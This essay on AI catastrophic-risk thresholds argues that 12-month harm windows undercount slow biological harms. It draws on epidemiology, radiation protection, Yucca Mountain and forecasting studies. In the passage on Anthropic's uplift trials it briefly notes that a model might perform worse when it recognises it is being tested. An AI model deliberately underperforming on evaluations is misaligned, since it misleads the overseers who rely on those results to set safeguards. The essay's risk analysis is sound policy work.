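Suppose a model creates both kinds of risk, and a rule allows each kind to cause at most one expected death in the 12 months after release. The company estimates that cyberattacks begun with the model's help in that year will cause 1.2 expected deaths, all immediately, and that biological attacks begun with its help in the same year will cause 40, after a three-stage delay.

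The cyber risk exceeds the threshold, with 1.2 expected deaths. The biological risk has 40 expected deaths but stays under the threshold, because only 2.3% of them, or 0.93, fall within the 12-month window. The company must therefore strengthen its safeguards against the cyber risk but not against the biological risk, which is 33 times as large.

Small delays could change the cyber result. If only 80% of the cyber deaths fell inside the window, as the dwell-time data might suggest, the figure would be 0.96 and both risks would pass.

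Estimates of expected deaths from two risks are comparable only if they include similar shares of the deaths each risk causes. Under a 12-month window, a limit of one expected death permits very different amounts of committed harm (the total from a year of activity, whenever it occurs) for different risks. This is a problem for one of the main arguments for risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies can state different risks, such as cyber and biological ones, in the same unit and set the same limit for each, so that they allocate their safety resources consistently.

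| Delay | Committed harm that a limit of one death permits |
|---|---|
| None | 1 expected death |
| Exponential, averaging three years | 6.7 |
| Three stages, averaging three years | 43 |
| Always a year or more | Any number |

The 12-month window also distorts which safeguards look worthwhile. Suppose the company can afford only one of two measures. One would prevent 0.3 expected deaths from cyberattacks, and the other 10 from biological attacks. The biological measure appears to prevent only 0.23 deaths within the window, so a company trying to minimize its reported risk would choose the cyber measure.

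A safeguard could improve the reported figure without saving anyone. If it delayed every cyberattack by a year but stopped none, the estimate would fall from 1.2 to zero. Delay has some value, since defenders can use the time to prepare, but counting a postponed death as a prevented one greatly overstates that value.

### Why a stricter limit is a poor repair

Koessler and colleagues recommend stricter limits for shorter periods. A stricter limit can't help when all of the harm falls outside the window, because the estimate is then zero, which meets any limit except a complete ban.

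When some of the harm falls within the 12-month window, a regulator could multiply the limit by the share that does. In the three-stage case, this would lower a limit of one expected death to 0.023, and the biological risk would exceed it, as it should. But the regulator would first have to know that the share was 2.3%. Although the formula for the share uses F only for delays of up to a year, F is a fraction of all the projects that ever succeed, including those that succeed in year four. Calculating F therefore requires the multi-year forecast that the short window was supposed to avoid.

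An error in that forecast can greatly change the estimated total. An estimate of 0.93 expected deaths inside the window implies about 6 deaths in total if the delay is exponential, 40 if it has three stages and 315 if it has six. All three assumptions give the same average delay, so a regulator who knew the average still could not tell which total was right.

A single stricter limit would also be far too strict for some risks. At 0.023, the company would have to reduce its cyber risk about fiftyfold, even though a reduction of one-sixth would bring committed harm below the original limit. To avoid this, the regulator would need a separate correction for each risk, and perhaps for each type of attacker, and would lose the common limit that made the thresholds comparable.

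Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how deadly a new disease is. Early in an outbreak, some patients who will die of the disease are still alive, so dividing deaths by cases gives too low a figure. Epidemiologists can correct this if they have data on the time between first symptoms and death, as Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009) do in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*.

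They tested a simplified version of the method on the 2003 outbreak of SARS in Hong Kong, where 17.2% of confirmed cases eventually died. Using data up to 27 March, early in the outbreak, and an average delay of 35.9 days, they estimated this share at 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.5% to 28.1%.

The correction was less certain for the 2009 influenza pandemic. By 1 May, two of the 399 people with confirmed cases in the United States had died, or 0.5%. Two deaths were too few to show how long patients took to die, so the researchers took the delay from earlier data on the same type of influenza. Their corrected estimate was 1.23%, but it ranged from 0.81% to 4.48% when they varied the assumed delay.

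AI developers have no earlier outbreak on which to base an estimate. Anterola and colleagues point out that a wrong estimate of cyber risk can be corrected against incident data, whereas for sophisticated biological attacks nobody can observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. They consider the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit, and if they are right, developers can't precisely correct such a limit either.

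### Does yearly reassessment catch the rest?

The best defence of a 12-month window is that companies will use it repeatedly. If a company estimates the coming year's harm each January, including harm from everything it has deployed so far, it will eventually count every death it can foresee. It will also estimate deaths in 2029 using the evidence available that year, which should be better than the evidence available in 2027.

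Under steady conditions, this defence has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose the company's models lead to 40 expected deaths from the biological projects that begin in each year of deployment. In the three-stage case, the yearly estimates would rise towards 40:

| Year | Delay of exactly three years | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 40 | 27 |
| 5 | 40 | 33 |
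| Much later | 40 | 40 |

The same result holds in radiation protection for a factory or power plant that releases radioactive material at a constant rate. ICRPaedia's *Dose commitment*, a glossary entry based on International Commission on Radiological Protection recommendations, defines the dose commitment as the average dose per person that will ever result from an event such as one year of releases. If the releases continue indefinitely at the same rate, the highest future yearly dose equals the dose commitment of one year of releases. If they stop, the yearly dose may never reach that level.

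The same exception applies to a model that a company withdraws after a year. In the three-stage case, the 40 expected deaths would be spread over many years, with at most about 10 in any year. The model would never exceed a limit of 11 deaths a year, even though one year of deployment had led to 40. A company-wide limit would reduce this problem if a similar model replaced the old one, because the harm from successive models would add up.

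Even when the yearly estimate rises above the limit, it does so after the company has made the deployment decision that led to the harm. With the three-stage delay, the company would exceed a limit of one expected death in its second January assessment. If it then stopped all further misuse, it would prevent the harm from the second year's projects, but about 39 of the 40 expected deaths from the first year's projects would still be to come. With a delay of exactly three years, the first breach would appear in the fourth January assessment. By then, three years of deployment would have locked in 120 expected deaths, none of which would have occurred yet.

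The defence also depends on counting harm from earlier deployments, which creates another problem. A company whose estimate includes 40 deaths from earlier models would exceed the limit even if its new model were perfectly safe, and withholding the new model would save nobody. A regulator might reasonably exempt the earlier models' harm. But the regulator would then judge each new model only on its own first-year figure of 0.93 deaths, and the other 39 deaths would never count against any release.

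Committed limits have practical problems too, and some radiation specialists did not welcome them. *The issues concerning the use of an annual as opposed to a committed dose limit* (Skrable, French and colleagues, 1985) reviews the concerns of people who worked under annual limits and faced a change to committed ones.

### When misuse grows every year

As long as misuse keeps growing, a yearly estimate understates the harm that the current year's attempts will cause, even if the company repeats it every year. Suppose the number of attempts doubles every year and each takes exactly three years. The harm in any given year then comes from attempts that began three years earlier, when there were one-eighth as many. Each yearly estimate is therefore only one-eighth of the harm that the attempts begun that year will cause.

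Deaths in an epidemic lag behind cases in the same way. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, in which deaths are reported three weeks after cases. Dividing deaths so far by cases so far then underestimates the fatality risk by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. If AI misuse doubled every year and the harm came three years later, the factor would be 2³, or 8.

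The underestimate is smaller when delays vary, because some of the newest and most numerous attempts finish early. For an exponential delay, Nishiura and colleagues give the fraction that is visible during steady growth as

1 ÷ (1 + rT)

where r is the growth rate and T is the average delay. Doubling every year corresponds to r ≈ 0.69, so with T = 3 the yearly estimate is about 32% of committed harm. *Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting*, a study of South Korean data, uses a more general formula that also covers delays in stages. For three equal stages, it becomes (1 + rT/3)⁻³, which gives about 21%.

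By the time the yearly estimate reaches the limit, attempts already made will cause much more harm in later years. If the delay is exactly three years, then in a year with one expected death, that year's new attempts will lead to eight more expected deaths. Attempts from the previous year will lead to four, and those from the year before that to two. Even if all misuse stopped at the end of that year, 14 expected deaths would follow.

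Nobody knows whether harmful attempts will double every year, and they can't do so forever. If they grew by 20% a year instead, the yearly estimate would be 58% of committed harm. If they doubled every year for a while and then levelled off, the estimate would catch up with committed harm three years after that. During those three years, yearly deaths would rise eightfold while the yearly number of attempts stayed the same, and a board might wrongly blame its newest models.

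### What a company can still change

Reassessment is most useful when a company can act on what it learns. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. Closing an account doesn't remove what its owner has already learned, but if an attacker still needs the model's help for the later stages of a project, any of these measures might stop an attack that began a year earlier. Some of the harm that looked committed would then be preventable.

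Zhang notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that allow anyone to run it, can no longer monitor use, update the safeguards on downloaded copies or take back access. The release decision therefore also covers misuse that begins in later years. If people misused a downloaded model at a steady rate for five years, a 12-month window would include only 20% of the harm even if every attack followed without delay. With a three-stage delay, it would include less than 0.5%. Later misuse might add less risk if better models had become available by then, but the developer would have to estimate this before the release.

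Companies may also not learn that anything has gone wrong. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) examined ten AI incidents, and variations on them, to see which ones a set of reporting rules would catch. It found that a developer may see its model help someone with a dangerous weapon but not see what follows, because the harm happens outside its systems. Yet most reporting duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only once harm has occurred. Anyone relying on such reports for an annual review would learn little about a three-year project during its first two years.

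Gomez and colleagues propose reporting some events at once, including help with biological weapons and the theft of a model's weights, without waiting for confirmed harm. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. An early report of AI-assisted weapons work could give police, laboratory suppliers and health authorities time to act, even if the developer could no longer withdraw its help.

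## Can risk over several years be estimated well enough to use?

Koessler and colleagues favour short windows partly because they think shorter periods are easier to assess. Forecasting research supports this to some extent. Accuracy usually falls as people forecast further ahead, although on some subjects it falls very little even over 25 years. But experts already disagree enormously about the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack in a single year, and choosing a shorter window doesn't reduce that disagreement.

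### How fast accuracy falls

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. Over 20 years he gathered 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, according to Mack's *Generalists in Foresight*. Most of the questions were about the next one, three or five years.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) summarises what that project found. Experts struggled to forecast more accurately than well-informed people from other fields. On changes of leader, policy and the economy, they also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation from past rates. Both groups became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, at a rate that varied by region, historical period and subject. This supports the case for short periods, but only up to five years, because most of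 the data stopped there.

To study longer-range forecasts, the researchers used questions that Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. Forecasters had estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by Tetlock and colleagues, reports accuracy as the "area under the curve". This is the probability that a forecaster had rated a country that went nuclear as more likely to do so than one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

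| Forecasters and subject | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists on nuclear weapons | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Generalists on nuclear weapons | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Both groups on border changes | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists forecast nuclear weapons questions almost as well 25 years ahead as five years ahead, but everyone's forecasts about borders got noticeably worse over the longer period. One explanation is that a country needs a few well-defined things to build a nuclear weapon, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, points out that expertise gave no advantage on the border questions, which were more than half of the total.

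A good ranking isn't enough for a risk threshold, though. If every forecaster had divided every probability by ten, the scores would be the same, but a company that did this could pass a limit it ought to fail. The follow-up also gives average 25-year forecasts for 23 countries, which allow a rough check on whether the probabilities were too high or too low overall. The specialists' probabilities add up to 3.8 new nuclear powers and the generalists' to 4.0, and the true number was three. That is close for a 25-year forecast, but the size of the gap is partly luck. If Iran, to which specialists gave a 52% chance, had tested a weapon, both totals would have been almost exact.

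Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success, leaving out those on which fewer than 5% or more than 25% of cases changed in 25 years. They also admit to small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. There is little other evidence on forecasts this long. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined past exercises but found little usable evidence in them, because forecasters were often too vague to score and rarely stated how confident they were.

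People tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up over several years. A 1% yearly risk comes to 63% over a century if the years are independent, but someone who averages the years instead of combining them will answer 1%. An assessor can avoid this mistake by asking experts about each year separately and then combining their answers.

### What experts expect for 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) applies these methods to AI and biology. The institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them how likely people were, in 2028 alone, to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%.

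The participants then assumed that AI had gained various abilities in the first quarter of 2026. The median specialist put the risk in 2028 at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers.

This question leaves a gap of at least 21 months between the new ability and the epidemic. If a company had released a model with that ability in early 2026 and counted harm for 12 months, its window would have closed before 2028 began. The specialists were therefore estimating exactly the kind of later harm that the window excludes. (Their 1.5% is still not the committed harm from one year's deployment, since it covers only one later year and includes attacks that began after 2026.)

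The participants' forecasts of AI's abilities were poor. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A shorter horizon would not have helped, since most participants would presumably have said no if asked whether AI would pass the test within a year.

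Later forecasting has not supported the 1.5% estimate either. The Forecasting Research Institute ran another survey after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median forecast for 2028 among the 77 participants was again 0.3%. The panels differed, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, have raised the figure. Perhaps forecasters had come to see the virology test as a weaker sign of danger.

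The institute ran the later survey alongside Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Forecasters overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%, compared with 16% for generalists with strong forecasting records. The groups were small, so this ranking may not be reliable. But the overall error shows that forecasts only a few months ahead can be badly wrong when nobody has run a similar experiment.

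The same forecasters disagreed far more about an outbreak. For 2028, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Even among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the middle half covered a 70-fold range. But after 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's predictions, their estimates came much closer together and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

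### Turning test results into yearly risk

Righetti starts from a possible laboratory test result and uses it to estimate the risk from lone attackers and very small groups who want to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimates how many people could make such a virus and avoid being stopped, how many of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would cause an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

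His main scenario has two conditions. In a randomised trial, AI must enable an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make an influenza virus. An expert panel must also judge that attack plans made with AI's help are satisfactory. The table shows how this scenario changes some of his estimates.

| Estimate | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering graduates able to make a virus | 1% | 11% |
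| Share of them who would try in a given year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

His 90% range for the yearly probability is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six specialists and five generalist forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower central figures of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because they might share mistaken assumptions.

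Righetti uses the year as his unit of time throughout. A company could adapt his method to estimate committed harm. It would count the attempts that begin in one year, then multiply that number by the chance that an attempt eventually succeeds and by the number of deaths a successful attempt would cause. It would not need to know when the deaths would occur.

To estimate harm within 12 months, the company would need all of those figures and the share of the harm that falls inside the window, which is very uncertain for slow projects. The 12-month estimate can therefore be harder to make, contrary to Koessler and colleagues' premise. The exception is when everyone agrees that an attack would take far more than a year. The company can then confidently report a figure near zero for the first 12 months, but this estimate is easy only because it excludes the later harm.

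An estimate over several years also has timing problems, because the chance that an attempt eventually succeeds depends on the safeguards in place when the attacker reaches each step.

### Why the biological evidence is too thin

Anterola and colleagues also count biological attacks by the year, but decline to put a number on the risk. They concentrate on the chance that an attempt succeeds, which they calculate by multiplying the chances of success at each of six stages. Small errors at each stage can therefore produce a large error in the result. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt has a 1.6% chance, but at 60% per stage it has a 4.7% chance, about three times as high.

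Some stages also offer more than one route. If an attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of succeeding, the stage has a 19% chance of success. An assessor who considered only one route would underestimate the risk by almost half.

Experts would have to supply most of these probabilities, because no test adequately measures a model's effect on the whole process. Anterola and colleagues find no test that covers every stage, that researchers beyond one company have validated, and that the best models have yet to master. On a virology test, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but the questions cover only part of the work.

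Anthropic's trials come closer to covering the whole process. Its Opus 4 model raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 raised them by 1.97, just under the company's threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and fall could be due to chance. A model might also perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

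Anterola and colleagues also have no record of sophisticated biological attacks to check their model against, and they would face the same gaps whether they estimated risk over a month or a decade.

### Distance and rarity

A forecast can be difficult because the event is far in the future or because it is rare, and a shorter time window helps only with the first problem. Ransomware losses five years from now are far off, but forecasters will get plenty of data in the meantime. An engineered epidemic could be hard to forecast even over the next year, because there may be no similar event to learn from.

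Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%. Even if the risk never changed, it would take about 198 years without an epidemic to rule out 1.5% with 95% confidence. A one-month window would give twelve times as many observations, but each would be a twelfth as likely to contain an epidemic, so the wait would be the same.

A 2022 forecasting tournament lets us compare near and distant estimates of the same rare event. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts into average yearly risks of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population. For 2023 to 2030, the risk is 0.04% a year for superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and 0.18% for specialists. For 2030 to 2050, it is 0.06% and 0.35%. The specialists' figure is about five times as high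 in the first period and six times as high in the second, so most of the disagreement is already present in the near-term estimates. Both groups' figures are 0.05% a year after 2050, but this agreement is probably weak evidence of how well anyone can foresee that period.

Superforecasters and specialists also gave similar estimates for catastrophic natural pandemics, for which there is more historical evidence. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives median estimates of 1% and 0.85%, respectively.

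Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much. The laboratory trial seems to have done more than discussion to narrow the range of forecasts, although the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. A company that wants a better risk estimate should probably pay for more trials before it shortens its window.

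Extending the window doesn't necessarily increase the disagreement between estimates. If the yearly risk stays constant, one-year estimates of 0.005% and 1% become five-year estimates of about 0.025% and 4.9%, and the higher is still roughly 200 times the lower. Extra years do add uncertainty when the yearly risk changes, as it almost certainly will for AI.

### Later models and better defences

Risk can change over several years partly because defences change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median specialist put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A company assessing harm three years ahead would have to guess whether such a law will exist by then, or give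 one estimate with it and one without. The two estimates would differ about threefold, which is a large difference for a budget but much smaller than a 200-fold disagreement about a single year.

Rivals' models are harder to deal with because they can affect the baseline for marginal risk. A competitor's new release does not change OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological threats or Google DeepMind's baseline for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues describe as a world without generative AI. But a company that compares its model with whatever else attackers could use has to forecast its competitors' releases.

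In an invented example, companies A and B have similar models, and the chance of an attack in the third year depends on which of those models are available.

| Models available | Chance of an attack in year three |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2% |
| Only A's | 1.0% |
| Only B's | 1.0% |
| Both | 1.1% |

A's model adds 0.8 percentage points of risk if A leaves B's model out of the baseline, but only 0.1 if A includes it. Under a limit of 0.5 points, A is over the limit in the first case and within it in the second. B can make the same calculation, so both companies may release their models and each claim to have added 0.1 points, although together they have raised the risk by 0.9.

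Including rivals' models in the baseline can also make a company look worse. Suppose an attacker needs both companies' models, perhaps because each refuses requests that the other accepts. The chance of an attack is 0.2% with neither model or only one, and 1.1% with both. Each company adds 0.9 percentage points if the baseline includes the other's model, so their combined total is 1.8 points, twice the real increase.

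The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide responsibility in such cases. It averages what A's model adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives second. In both examples, each company's share is 0.45 points, and the shares add up to 0.9. This is a fair way to divide a total, but it can mislead a company that is deciding what to do now. If B has already published a similar model for anyone to download, A's release adds only 0.1 points, even though A's Shapley share is 0.45.

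A should be careful with that argument if B has not yet released its model. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker standards, others come under pressure to do the same. If A's release would lead B to release its model, B's model is partly a consequence of A's decision and does not belong in the baseline.

A 12-month window reduces this guesswork but doesn't remove it, because the best freely available models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. A longer window doesn't always require forecasting every model released before an attack. If a group needs help only at the start of a three-year project, the company mainly has to estimate what else the group could have used then and how long it would have waited for an alternative.

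## What could replace or supplement a 12-month window?

To count harm beyond the first 12 months, regulators or developers can lengthen the window or apply the limit to something else, such as a year of deployment, a release decision or a model's abilities. The US government faced a similar choice over a planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and first chose a window that could end long before the danger peaked.

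### The 10,000-year window at Yucca Mountain

The government planned to bury up to 70,000 tonnes of radioactive waste about 300 metres underground. Metal containers and dry rock would hold it for thousands of years, but the containers would eventually corrode, and water could then carry radioactive material towards wells. One substance in the waste, neptunium-237, takes more than two million years to lose half its radioactivity.

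In 1992, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a safety standard "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. According to the D.C. Circuit's judgment in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the Academy recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest risk, which might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. The Academy thought scientists could assess most of the site's geology for about a million years, and it found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. It also repeated a criticism from an earlier study that a 10,000-year limit "makes compliance rather easy".

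EPA nevertheless set a limit for only the first 10,000 years. Its 2001 standard capped the radiation dose to a hypothetical neighbour of the site at 0.15 millisieverts a year. The Department of Energy, which would run the site, also had to calculate and publish the peak dose after 10,000 years, but no limit applied to it.

The agency gave five reasons for choosing 10,000 years. It already used that period for other long-lived hazardous materials, its general standard for nuclear waste used it too, and so did many programmes abroad. Regulating until the dose peaked might be unprecedented, whereas a shorter period would focus attention on things people can control, such as the design of the waste store. Forecasts of human exposure over longer periods were also very uncertain.

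The first three reasons concern consistency with other rules, not the waste itself, so they would be equally good whether the peak dose came in year 5,000 or year 500,000. Using the business cycle to justify 12 months has the same weakness, because it would lead to the same window for a danger that takes a week and one that takes five years.

In July 2004, the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year limit. It held that the law required EPA to base its standard on the Academy's advice, which EPA had instead rejected, and that publishing later doses without limiting them did not fix this. The ruling was narrow. EPA points out that the court did not find the standard unprotective, and the court remarked that it might have viewed the case very differently if the agency had started from the peak dose and then adjusted for policy concerns.

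The agency's next proposal, in 2005, kept the old limit for the first 10,000 years and added one of 3.5 millisieverts a year for the rest of the million years. The agency got this figure by comparing natural radiation near the site with natural radiation in Colorado. Most people who commented on the new limit opposed it, many because they thought it too high and unfair to future generations. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) reduced it to 1 millisievert a year, the limit that international bodies recommend for the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses such sites, had to change its own rules to match, and did so the next March in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

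The later limit is almost seven times as high as the earlier one. EPA explained that nobody can be as confident in a forecast for a million years as in one for 10,000, so applying the stricter limit to the whole period would not be a reasonable test of the site.

The agency also changed its proposal to compare the later limit with the median of the Department's computer projections. It switched to the mean after critics said the median would discount the worst projections. An AI company that consults experts has to make the same choice. If three experts estimate 0.1, 0.5 and 30 expected deaths, the median is 0.5 and the mean is about 10.

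In 2001 EPA called a standard for the time of peak dose impractical, but in 2008 it issued one. This was possible partly because the rules required the Department to allow for changes in geology and climate but let it assume that society and technology would stay as they are now. An AI company could similarly calculate later harm on the assumption that today's defences stay in place. This would be less realistic for AI, where technology changes every few months, but it would stop a company from lowering its estimate by predicting better defences.

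### One biological threshold in seven versions

The table starts with a 12-month threshold for biological attacks and rewrites it for six other designs. All the numbers are placeholders.

| Design | Biological threshold |
|---|---|
| 12-month window | The model may add at most 1 expected death from biological attacks in the 12 months after release. |
| One longer window | The model may add at most 1 expected death from biological attacks in the 5 years after release. The same 5 years apply to all other risks. |
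| A window for each risk | The model may add at most 1 expected death from biological attacks in the 6 years after release. For cyberattacks, the window is 12 months. |
| Limit on committed harm | One year of deployment may add at most 1 expected death from biological attacks, counting deaths up to 10 years after that year. |
| Limit on an earlier event | The model may add at most a 1% chance that a group planning an attack masters the laboratory work in the 12 months after release. |
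| Limit per decision | No decision to release or upgrade a model may add more than 1 expected death from biological attacks, counting deaths up to 10 years later. |
| Capability threshold | The company must strengthen its safeguards before release if the model raises the share of novices who complete a set laboratory task by half a percentage point. |

The model in the earlier example is a useful test case. One year of its deployment leads to 40 expected deaths from biological attacks, after a three-stage delay averaging three years, and 1.2 from cyberattacks, without delay. Only 0.93 of the 40 biological deaths occur within 12 months of release, so the model stays below the original biological threshold.

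### One longer window for every risk

A five-year window would include about 33 of the 40 expected deaths, so the model would fail by a wide margin. The change is also easy to explain, since the company only replaces one number in its policy.

But lengthening a window that starts at the release date also adds years of use. If the model stays in service for five years with the same amount of misuse each year, its cyber total rises from 1.2 expected deaths to 6, although the model is no more dangerous. The biological total is then 200 expected deaths, of which the window includes 87. Harm from projects that begin in the fifth year counts only if it occurs before that year ends, as under the 12-month window.

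A company could reasonably object that, with a five-year window meant to catch slow biological projects, it would also have to forecast five years of cybercrime. Nobody knows what cyber defences will look like in five years, and the company might have withdrawn the model by then. Counting only misuse from the first year of deployment, and tracking the effects of that misuse for five years, would partly answer the objection. This would be a limit on committed harm with a fairly short follow-up period.

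### A different window for each risk

Drug regulation offers a partial precedent for varying the period. Medicines can contain traces of chemicals that damage DNA and may cause cancer. *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, sets limits for these chemicals that depend on how long patients take the drug.

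The guideline starts from a dose of 1.5 micrograms a day for life, which should cause less than one extra cancer per 100,000 people. Over 70 years, or 25,550 days, that adds up to 38.3 milligrams. ICH assumes the risk depends on the total dose, so people who take a drug for a shorter time can safely take more of the impurity each day. The last column shows each daily limit multiplied by the longest treatment in its category.

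| Length of treatment | Daily limit | Largest total dose |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 120 micrograms | 3.6 milligrams |
| 1 to 12 months | 20 micrograms | 7.3 milligrams |
| 1 to 10 years | 10 micrograms | 36.5 milligrams |
| More than 10 years | 1.5 micrograms | 38.3 milligrams |

The limits for short treatments are lower than dividing the total dose by the number of days would give. Spreading the whole 38.3 milligrams over a month would allow nearly 1,300 micrograms a day, more than ten times the guideline's limit. In early clinical trials, when nobody knows whether the drug works, the aim is to keep the risk closer to one in a million.

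Only the length of exposure varies in this scheme. A cancer that appears 30 years after a one-month treatment still counts, because the limits rest on lifetime risk. The guideline therefore supports different activity periods for different products, and gives no support to the idea of ignoring late harm from any of them. (It does allow exceptions for patients with a short life expectancy, who may not live long enough to develop the cancer.)

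For AI, a regulator would need a principle for choosing the windows. It could make each window long enough to include at least 90% of the harm from the first year's misuse. In the example, this would mean 12 months for cyberattacks and six years for biological attacks. Estimates for the two risks would then include similar shares of the harm, so the regulator could use the same limit for both.

The weak point is how risks are classified. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a laboratory's computers, and an accomplice uses the stolen data to make a virus. If the company calls this a cyber risk, the deaths may fall outside the shorter window. The obvious remedy is to classify risks by the final harm, so that deaths from a virus always get the long window.

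A company could also divide one large risk into several small ones, each within its own limit. ICH guards against a similar problem by setting a combined limit for drugs that contain three or more of these impurities. For lifelong treatment, the combined limit is 5 micrograms a day, so four impurities could not all reach their individual limits of 1.5 micrograms.

### A limit on committed harm

A third option is to count one year of activity but follow its effects for much longer. The model in the example would then have a total of 40 expected deaths and would fail. Ten years of follow-up would include more than 99% of those deaths. The cyber figure would stay at 1.2, because the company would still count only one year of use.

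The design follows committed dose in radiation protection, and the lifetime cancer risk behind the drug limits works similarly. This design also makes it easiest to compare different risks, because it counts fast and slow deaths alike.

Critics can fairly ask why an AI company should answer for a death ten years after someone used its model. By then the attacker will have made many choices of his own, and the police, laboratory suppliers and health authorities will all have had chances to stop him. An estimate of expected deaths already allows for those chances, but the company also needs a rule about causes. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. They add that a threshold might cover harm by malicious users but exclude indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

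Another objection is that a company could understate the risk, since nobody can check a ten-year estimate until years later. Koessler and colleagues mention one safeguard for risk estimates in general, which is to give different assessors different parts of the problem. For example, three assessors might separately estimate how much the model helps with acquiring, producing and releasing an agent. None of them would know what estimate would keep the total below the limit.

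The company might also follow the EPA and set a looser limit for later harm. If it copied the ratio between the two Yucca Mountain limits, it could permit 1 expected death in the first 12 months and about 6.7 after that. The model in the example would still exceed the second limit, because about 39 of its 40 expected deaths come after the first 12 months.

Later harm does not obviously deserve a looser limit. EPA was comparing people alive today with people who might live near the site in half a million years, whereas most victims of an attack in 2029 are already alive. If an assessor has already reduced the estimate because the attack may never happen, discounting it again would count the same doubt twice. The better argument for a looser limit is that long forecasts contain larger errors, so a strict limit may block more harmless models. Koessler and colleagues treat this trade-off as a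 value judgement about how many false alarms to accept for each danger missed.

A company that distrusts its long-range estimate can also use it without letting it decide the release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more extensive tests. Either requirement would give the estimate more effect than the later doses had under the 2001 Yucca Mountain standard, which required the Department only to publish them.

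### A limit on an earlier event

A threshold can apply to something that happens before anyone is hurt. The Yucca Mountain limits restrict radiation doses rather than cancer deaths, and limits on core damage in reactors work the same way. For AI, Koessler and colleagues expect the probability of an event such as acquiring a weapon to be easier to estimate than the harm that follows, but they expect an acceptable probability to be harder to choose.

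To set a limit on the chance that a group acquires a weapon, the regulator still has to estimate how likely the group is to use it and how many people an attack would kill, although it can do this once instead of for every model. Suppose half of the groups that acquire a weapon use it, and each attack kills 2,000 people on average. Each acquisition then leads to 1,000 expected deaths, so a limit of one expected death is equivalent to a 0.1% limit on the chance of acquisition. If only one group in 20 uses its weapon, the equivalent limit is 1%.

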